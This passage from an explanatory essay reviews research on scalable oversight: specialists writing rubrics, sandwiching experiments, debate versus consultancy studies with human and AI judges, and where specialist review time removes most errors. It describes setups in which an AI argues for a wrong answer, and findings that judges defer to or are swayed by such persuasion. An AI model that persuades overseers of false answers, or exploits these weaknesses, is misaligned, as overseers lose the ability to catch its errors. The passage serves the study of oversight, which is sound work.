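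Reading the answers had mixed effects. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added a rule against them, but the models added nothing about errors or gaps. All three groups also began writing criteria that described what the answers already contained. A specialist who starts from an AI's answer may therefore approve its contents without considering what a good answer should include.

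The researchers recommend that specialists write detailed criteria before seeing any output and review the output later if there is time. Lay users can then add criteria for clarity, and models can handle basic checks. This division of labour is sensible, but the study compared criteria and did not test whether the full process catches more errors. It was also small and gave only simple instructions to models that are now old. A rubric written by one specialist can also turn a personal preference into a requirement. For example, one dietitian required a particular formula for daily fluid intake, but her colleagues might use another.

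### Sandwiching

AI researchers call the problem of supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisor *scalable oversight*. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study it, now known as *sandwiching*, in which a model's ability lies between that of a non-specialist and a specialist. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, the non-specialist supervises the model using some method, and specialists evaluate the result. The closer the result comes to what specialist supervision would have achieved, the more successful the method is.

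In an early test that Samuel Bowman and colleagues published in 2022, people who could question a chatbot answered hard questions more accurately than either unaided people or the chatbot alone. This looked like evidence that non-specialists can get correct answers from an unreliable model by questioning it.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. That is a good strategy, but it doesn't help when only the chatbot can answer the question.

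Their first study used questions on which participants knew little. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of those, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. If a model's mistakes were consistent, participants would have no contradictions to notice.

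Results were no better in the second study, even though participants had time and the internet, and the researchers paid $17.50 per question. Participants who saw the model's answers were right 73–74% of the time, slightly less often than the model itself (75%). Ten people who worked without any AI averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 who had seen its answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI lowered the others' accuracy, but the result gives no sign that it helped them.

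### Debate

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides which answer is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally able opponent can attack it. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

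Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote the text against each other, which helps a judge considerably, but no single text settles a dispute about a drug.

More recent experiments have used questions of fact. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about Covid-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy, but they remained overconfident.

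In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific topics that few people know about and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy had no significant effect. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 51% to 58%, was not statistically significant.

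Combining several judges' votes, using the weighting rule that gave the best group result, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among judges was riskier because, in groups of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted it. Debates did not reliably help individual AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

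Debate has therefore beaten consultancy in both experiments with human judges, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and few people would use a chatbot that unreliable. If a model is usually right, debate should be compared with simply accepting its answer. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published method that had given human judges an advantage over consulting a modern model that chose its own answer. A judge who is right 58% or even 70% of the time would make a 90% accurate system much less accurate by overruling it whenever they disagreed.

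Showing people both sides does not always help. When Jain and colleagues gave workers an argument for each possible verdict on the doubtful sentences, the workers did about as well as those without help. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who read arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. Debate may be most useful when an employer already suspects an error.

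Oversight may also get harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but all four games succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Where specialists' time changes the result most

Most of these methods exist because there aren't enough specialists to judge everything. Specialists also disagree, as the dietitians and psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' earlier study did on about a quarter of the answers. They sometimes change right answers to wrong ones, so a cardiologist who reviewed every answer from a very accurate system could make the results less accurate overall.

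These are good reasons not to send specialists everything, but they don't justify doing without them. The benefit of each hour they spend can vary enormously. For a batch of similar items, the number of errors removed per hour is

items reviewed per hour × ((1 − a)c − a·o)

Suppose a specialist corrects 90% of errors and spoils 2% of right answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she removes a net 2.6 errors per 100 items. If she reviews only doubtful items, on which the AI is right 60% of the time, she removes about 35. At the same speed, she removes about 13 times as many errors per hour by reviewing only the doubtful items, and the benefit would be greater still if errors on those items were also more dangerous.

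The specialist's time is even more useful when she corrects work that others will reuse. Correcting an answer key or a rubric improves every later test that uses it, whereas correcting one chatbot answer helps one patient. The benefit is less certain for training data because her labels are combined with everyone else's, and on some questions a small share of specialist ratings won't change which answer gets the higher reward.

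The specialist should also review a random sample of items, including those on which the AI and the non-specialists are confident. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong on nearly 8% of the sentences that would have skipped human review because it was confident about them. A random sample of 100 of those sentences would have contained about eight errors, enough to show that the AI's confidence did not guarantee accuracy. The same sample can show how many errors the non-specialists miss and how many they add. An employer needs both figures to decide whether to keep their review.

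When specialists disagree, a second opinion is useful if they exchange reasons. In the review of Humanity's Last Exam, one specialist sometimes knew of an old paper that the others had missed, and a simple vote would have discarded that information. If specialists still disagree after this exchange, the question probably doesn't belong in an answer key that allows only one right answer.

Some questions are too broad for any one specialist. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using weak signals from people who can't solve the whole problem. For example, a cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be able to say that it isn't in the heart. The paper offers statistical methods for evaluating a model from such partial judgements without a complete answer key. These methods still require each specialist to be right about their own part,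 and someone to know which specialist to ask.
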